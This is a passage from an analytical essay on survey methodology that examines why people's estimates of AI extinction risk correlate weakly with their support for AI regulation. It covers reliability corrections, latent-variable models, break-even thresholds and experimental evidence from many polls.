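| Errors in common | Correlation between the two extinction answers | Correlation of the second with support | Slope from the instrument | True slope |
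|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Between the two extinction answers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Between the second answer and support | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The pollster would see the same numbers in the first two rows, so the survey wouldn't reveal the mistake. The best protection is to choose formats unlikely to share errors. In the risk-ladder experiments, comparison risks didn't make people's numbers a better guide to their beliefs. But a second format can be useful without being better than the first, as long as its errors have different causes.

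One existing data set has something like two answer formats. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory had 500 Americans and Dutch people rank likely causes of extinction and also give a percentage for AI, before and after a video or news article. According to Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, the average percentage rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. It would be more interesting to correlate the two answers people gave beforehand, since the video or article could not have influenced them. But people gave both answers in one sitting, so a passing mood could have affected both.

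### Estimate the hidden belief

With three or more answers from each person, a researcher can drop the assumption that they are equally reliable. A *latent-variable model* treats the belief as a hidden quantity that influences every answer, and estimates how strongly each answer depends on it. Suppose that in another survey people type a percentage, choose a range and pick a phrase. The typed percentage correlates at 0.40 with the range and 0.30 with the phrase, and the range and phrase correlate at 0.48. The reliability of the typed percentage is then

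0.40 × 0.30 / 0.48 = 0.25.

The same calculation gives 0.64 for the range and 0.36 for the phrase. If the pollster had asked for only the percentage and the range, the simpler method would have given 0.40 for both, which is too low for the range and too high for the percentage.

The assumption is that the three answers are correlated only because they reflect the same belief. The researcher can't test this with only three answers, because the model can usually reproduce their correlations exactly even if the assumption is false. A fourth answer allows a partial test.

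De Bresser fitted a model of this kind to all the survival answers together. The stable part of each person's outlook correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9 between the two surveys, compared with 0.53 to 0.68 for single answers. So people can have a fairly steady view of their own survival even if their single answers are noisy. The same might be true of AI extinction, but we'd need to ask several questions about it to find out.

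The method can also show that noise isn't the whole explanation. In *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares*, Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues (2020) studied more than 4,000 customers of the investment company Vanguard. In theory, people who expect higher returns from shares, or who tolerate more risk, should hold more of their money in shares. Accounting for survey error doubled the estimated associations, but they were still only about 5% as strong as the theory predicts. Ameriks and colleagues concluded that the rest of the gap probably reflects people's actual behavior.

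Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, also found that investors' portfolios responded weakly to their beliefs. Some investors were persistently more optimistic than others, but a person who expected the stock market to return one percentage point more held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. A stable belief can therefore have little influence on a decision, even when the person's own money is at stake.

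### Average several questions

Averaging is the easiest remedy to build into a new survey, because errors in different questions partly cancel out. If each question has a reliability of 0.4, three of them together have

3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67,

provided that they measure the same thing and their errors are independent.

*Genetic counselling and the intention to undergo prophylactic mastectomy* has a good method for extinction surveys to copy. Women compared their own risk of breast cancer with the average woman's, completed the sentence "My risk of developing breast cancer (again) is … out of 100", and rated their risk from very low to very high. The researchers standardized the three answers and averaged them. Cronbach's alpha was 0.78 before counselling and 0.73 after, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between the questions. That's close to the lower retest correlations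 for survival.

A high alpha doesn't guarantee that a scale measures the right thing. The 18-question scale in *Associations between fear of medical imaging radiation, risk perception* had an alpha of 0.92, but only six questions were about people's considered judgement of the risk. The other 12 covered feelings and experience, including worry. A similar scale for AI might be very repeatable but, like YouGov's question about concern, wouldn't isolate how likely people think extinction is.

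Averaging policy questions can cause a different problem by hiding a link that exists for only some of them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was related to views on fully autonomous lethal force, but it wasn't broadly associated with the average of all six ratings. If belief in extinction affected support for a pause but not for other AI policies, a broad policy index could hide the link in the same way.

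Jungherr and colleagues also predicted that people who saw AI as risky would be less supportive of military AI, but found that they were more supportive. Independent random error can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, though it can change the sign of a coefficient in a regression with several noisy predictors. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, more reliable questions about risk would strengthen that unexpected link.

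### Rank AI against other dangers

Some people struggle with tiny probabilities but could easily say whether AI worries them more than nuclear war. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 58% of the population would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 9% AI. An earlier YouGov poll, in which people chose from a list, produced a similar order, though more people (17%) chose AI. This suggests that the order is fairly stable for the public as a whole, but it doesn't show whether individuals would name the same three dangers again.

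Respondents could name only three dangers, so whether they named AI could depend on their views about other dangers. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, and Rethink Priorities suspects this may be because they were much less likely to name climate change.

The list also puts most people in the same group, those who didn't name AI. Even if the 9% who named AI were exactly the people who thought AI extinction most likely, and beliefs followed a bell curve, naming AI would correlate only about 0.57 with the belief. A full ranking of ten dangers would separate people better, but it would measure relative danger, and the case for a pause depends on how likely AI extinction is. Someone who ranks AI first may give it a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, while someone who ranks it second, behind nuclear war, may give it 20%.

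## Could measurement error alone explain the weak link?

Measurement error alone probably doesn't explain the weak link. Noise could easily halve the correlation between extinction estimates and policy preferences. But Elsey and Moss found that answers to the same extinction question were more clearly linked to one policy than to another, and noise in the extinction answers can't explain that difference. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% may also have good reason to want the same policy, which would weaken the link even in a survey with no measurement error.

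### The noise explanation at its strongest

The noise explanation doesn't need any single fault to be extreme. Suppose the real correlation between believing in extinction and wanting the government to act is 0.6, and 15% of respondents type a number unrelated to what they believe. For everyone else, the typed percentage has a reliability of 0.3, because some are rounding and others are translating a phrase. The policy question has a reliability of 0.5. The survey would then show a correlation of about

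0.85 × 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.20,

almost exactly the 0.19 from the 2018 survey of American online workers. A researcher would conclude that beliefs about extinction hardly matter, when they would in fact account for 36% of the variation in what people want.

If this is what is happening, we should expect several other things:

- Better questions about extinction should show a stronger link.
- The link should be stronger among numerate people and experts.
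- If we correct a weak correlation for unreliability, the result should be close to what good questions find.
- Noise in an extinction question should weaken its links with different policies in the same proportion.
- Anything that changes people's beliefs should change their average support for policies, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average.

### Better questions

The highest published correlations do come from better questions. The average of four risk ratings in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* correlated 0.60 with support for slowing AI down, but three of the four ratings weren't about extinction.

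*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) used the same survey to build a score focused more closely on existential risk. The score combined the extinction statement with one about whether humanity will be able to control powerful AI and another about how important AI safety is. People with high scores tended to favour bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot–human hybrids. A ban on robot–human hybrids would do little to stop AI from killing everyone, so the link may partly reflect general unease about where technology is going.

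Measurement error would explain only part of the gap between the correlations of 0.19 and 0.60 if the typed percentage and the government-priority slider in the 2018 survey each had a reliability of 0.5. Correcting for that reliability raises the 2018 correlation to 0.19 / 0.5 = 0.38. The 0.60 correlation also rises when corrected. Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 for the risk ratings and 0.77 for the slowdown ratings, and using these as reliabilities gives 0.60 / √(0.88 × 0.77) ≈ 0.73, which is still about twice the corrected 2018 figure.

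Measurement error alone could explain the gap only if the typed percentage had a reliability as low as about 0.14. Other single survey questions, about people's survival or their willingness to take financial risks, have shown retest correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Extinction is harder to think about than either, so 0.14 is possible, but it would be remarkably low. The habit of agreeing with every statement may also have inflated the 0.73. Overall, the comparison is moderate evidence against measurement error as the only explanation.

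A more direct test would measure the correlation between agreement with the extinction statement alone and support for each policy. Anyone could run it, because the data behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* are openly available. Nobody appears to have published such correlations for typed percentages about AI, with or without a correction for measurement error.

### Numerate people and experts

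The prediction about numerate people also seems untested. The closest evidence is about knowledge of AI instead of numeracy. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, scored people on how well they knew what AI can already do. It also asked about "superhuman AI", meaning systems much better than the best humans at almost every mental task.

| | High score (24% of people) | Moderate (61%) | Low (15%) |
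|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Nobody should develop it, at least until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

The more people knew, the more likely they were to take extinction seriously and to want restrictions. But these are group averages, and if the two answers were unrelated within each group, the differences between groups would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 across the whole sample. The table therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the link is stronger among people who know more.

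The low scorers' other answers do look noisier. Between 48% and 52% of them called each of six risks a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and between 51% and 59% called each of six benefits a good reason to develop it. Among high scorers, the figures ranged from 66% to 79% for the risks and from 53% to 71% for the benefits. Low scorers may have found all twelve reasons about equally good, but we would see much the same pattern if many of them answered roughly at random.

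Some people who work in AI or machine learning also gave inconsistent answers. In this group, 52% supported unrestricted development, and even more supported "heavily regulated" development. At least 4% of the group must therefore have supported both, and the true overlap could be far larger.

Field surveyed only experts, and the link between their views on AI risk and their preferred timing for AGI was presumably above 0.25. To test the prediction, we would also need the public's answers to the same questions.

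### One extinction question, two policies

Elsey and Moss found no robust link between expecting extinction and supporting an FDA-style regulator, and this is the hardest result to explain by noise. Their respondents chose phrases instead of giving percentages, so confusion about percentages can't be the reason.

A good but limited defense of the noise explanation is that answers given as phrases are noisy too, and that using a single noisy question and controlling for other worries about AI could easily hide a modest connection.

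But the same people's answers to the same extinction question did track support for a pause, with the same controls. Suppose, hypothetically, that the correlation was 0.3 for the pause and 0.1 for the regulator. Noise in the extinction answers shrinks both correlations by the same factor, so it can't create a threefold difference. If the real links were equally strong, the regulator question would need a ninth of the pause question's reliability, such as 0.09 against 0.8. It's hard to see why a question about whether a federal agency should regulate AI would be that much less reliable.

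Lundgren and Tallberg show that single questions that don't ask for a probability can detect a link between views of AI and views on regulation. They asked whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, and whether AI requires regulation, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answers were positively associated. However, with 14,239 respondents even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, so the link they detected could be very weak.

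### A low bar for action

A better explanation for the difference between the two policies is that people need less convincing to support a cheap policy than an expensive one. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about risk in the public debate, applies this idea to AI, arguing that the worse the possible outcome, the lower the probability at which we should take it seriously.

Suppose a licensing rule would cost the world $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes extinction. We count only the 8 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of US regulators. Leah thinks the chance of extinction is 1%, so for her the rule prevents 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths, worth $8 trillion. Marcus thinks the chance is 50%, so for him the benefit is $400 trillion. Their estimates differ by a factor of 50, but both of them should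 support the rule, as should anyone who puts the risk above 0.125%, where the benefit equals the cost.

A worldwide ban might halve the risk but cost $100 trillion in lost growth and delayed medicine. The break-even probability is then 2.5%, so Marcus should support the ban and Leah should oppose it.

| Extinction estimate | Benefit of the licensing rule (cost: $1 trillion) | Benefit of the ban (cost: $100 trillion) |
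|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.08 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $40 trillion |
| 50% | $400 trillion | $2,000 trillion |

A low break-even point can greatly weaken the correlation between extinction estimates and policy support, even without noise. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 put the probability of extinction at 0%, 30 at 1%, 20 at 5%, 15 at 10% and 15 at 50%. Each person reports this belief perfectly and supports a policy if and only if their estimate is above the break-even point.

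| Break-even probability | Supporters | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 80 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 2.5% | 50 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 15 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Beliefs completely determine support in every row, but the ordinary correlation for the cheapest policy is only 0.30. It is low because most of the variation in the estimates comes from the difference between 1% and 50%, which doesn't affect support. If everyone's estimate were above the break-even point, everyone would support the policy and there would be no correlation to measure.

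This account also predicts that support for a cheap policy will be low among people who answer close to zero, jump at some small probability and stay flat after that. If noise is the main problem, support should instead rise gradually across the whole range of estimates. A pollster could check by plotting support against the estimates, though noise would blur the jump.

The existing evidence fits reasonably well with the idea that people need to see only a small risk before they support regulation. A pause is presumably more costly than a regulator, and it had the clearer link in Elsey and Moss's poll. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, perceived risk predicted support for bans somewhat better than support for slowing AI down. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which US voters rated large-scale AI risks as more likely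 than AI experts did, yet both groups favoured regulation. The anonymised answers behind *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) are public and could help show whether individuals follow the same pattern.

People can also support a strong measure without being sure of the danger. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on a survey of early signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause, argues that the letter's 50,000 signatories almost certainly weren't all sure that AI poses an existential risk.

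The low-bar explanation holds only if people's stated percentages are roughly sincere. When the Forecasting Research Institute's graduates switched to the "1 in X" format, their median estimate for AI extinction was 1 in 30 million. At that probability, the licensing rule prevents about 27 expected deaths, far too few to justify $1 trillion. If the tiny numbers are closer to what people believe, most people are below the bar, and their support for regulation must come from something else.

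### When nearly everyone agrees

Many AI policies are so popular that there isn't much disagreement for extinction estimates to explain. In a survey Bryson Gillette carried out for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and only 12% opposed strong regulation (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). In the same survey, 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and just 5% wanted companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible.

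A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters was even more lopsided, with 86% wanting a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Both organisations campaign on AI risk and described the issue to respondents in their own words, so the percentages may be somewhat high.

This matters less than it might seem. Suppose belief in extinction and enthusiasm for a policy both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. Also suppose the pollster measures belief perfectly but records only whether people support the policy.

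| Share who support the policy | Correlation in the survey |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 73% | 0.37 |
| 86% | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.24 |

Most of the drop in correlation comes from reducing enthusiasm to a yes or no. Going from an evenly split policy to one with 73% support lowers the correlation by only another 0.03. Lopsided answers would have to be combined with noise, a low threshold or very skewed estimates to bring it down from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.2.

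Answers to closely related questions can be only weakly correlated. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of survey answers to estimate how views on AI are related. Among people who said current rules aren't strict enough, 93.4% supported legal requirements for AI, compared with 72.9% of those who said the rules are too strict. Within these two groups, the correlation between the two answers can't be above about 0.28, whatever the groups' relative sizes. Both questions are about how tightly governments should control AI, and neither involves a probability.

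### Other reasons for supporting or opposing a policy

Some people who oppose making AI extinction risk a priority don't dispute the probability of extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined reactions to the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers recruited 1,101 Americans and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

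| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |

Fewer than a quarter said outright that AI wouldn't cause extinction. Several other themes also suggest a low estimate, such as the belief that humans will stay in control. Together, these groups make up at most 62%, including a few people who dismissed the idea as science fiction or noted that AI has no body. The true figure is lower because some people gave two of these reasons. At least 38% therefore mentioned nothing about how likely extinction is.

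Many of them compared AI with climate change, pandemics or war. Two people can both put the chance of AI extinction at 5% and disagree about whether it is a priority because one is more worried about the climate. The statement prompts this comparison by naming other dangers, so how people rank dangers probably matters less for a plain question about a regulator. Some who rejected the statement still wanted AI monitored or controlled. The researchers also warn that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones afterwards.

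People who support restrictions may be thinking of harms other than extinction. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 65% said the same about the concentration of power and 61% about changes to society and human values. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still support a pause for either of the other two reasons.

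Messages about extinction do worse when people have to choose between concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something like sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last. This suggests that other worries drive more political action, but the ranking is relative, so messages about existential risk may still persuade people. The study didn't ask people how likely they thought extinction was, so it can't show whether these messages worked better on those who thought it likely.

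Doubts about whether a policy would work should also weaken the link, because they lower the *d* in the condition for a worthwhile pause. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, people who had more trust in the government's ability to regulate AI were more supportive of slowing it down. With perceived risk and other views held fixed, support rose by 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust. But trust correlated only −0.12 with perceived risk, so it could have lowered the correlation between risk and support by only about 0.12 × 0.16 ≈ 0.02.

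Pessimism about the outcome doesn't always turn people against a policy, either. The Future of Life Institute reports that around half of adults expect companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. Since 73% want heavy regulation, at least a fifth must both want it and expect minimal safeguards.

### Does support rise when estimates rise?

If people's beliefs drive their policy preferences, changing the beliefs should change the preferences. Testing this is a good way around the noise problem, because random errors scatter individual answers but barely affect the average of a large group. If an article raises average belief by one unit and average support by half a unit, noise doesn't shrink the ratio of 0.5 the way it shrinks a correlation.

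Kestin and Soares measured both averages at the Harvard event in March 2026, although they asked about priority rather than a specific policy. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction, then discussed objections with Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. The mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment rose by 6.4 percentage points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because the researchers used the midpoint of each range and the median moved up by one range.

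The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Most of the 89 people already strongly agreed, so only about 24 could agree more strongly. The number who strongly agreed rose by about 11, which is quite a large change for a group that size.

The event is still weak evidence that higher estimates cause stronger support. No control group answered twice without hearing the talk, and the discussion could have raised both answers separately. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of the 180 people there completed both surveys. Before the talk, 93% already agreed, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll and roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

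Randomised experiments solve the control-group problem. Field randomly gave AI experts one of four texts, including a news article that didn't mention extinction. The experts' views on risk moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some of their 815 American participants to read longer texts, articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and these readers' views of AI shifted substantially. The survey covered loss of human control, jobs and safety testing, among other subjects, but not support for policies. Even if it had, readers might have become keener on regulation without changing their minds about the risk, because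 the articles themselves called for "immediate, proactive measures".

The closest test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third.

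Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether participants would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people, they added questions about AI policies. The article's main text doesn't report the effects on any of these answers, but the data and code are public, so someone could fairly easily check whether the headlines that raised perceived risk also raised support.

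If the existential headlines increased support for regulation, concern about misinformation or job losses could be the reason, because in the first experiment the headlines also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points. The capability question may also have mixed how likely a harm is with how large its impact would be, as the researchers recognised.

The second experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect on support. Suppose the headlines raised belief in extinction by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief adds 0.5 standard deviations of support. Support would then rise by 0.1 standard deviations. With about 750 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so the experiment would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant effect. If each standard deviation of belief adds only 0.2 standard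 deviations of support, the experiment would need nearly 10,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.
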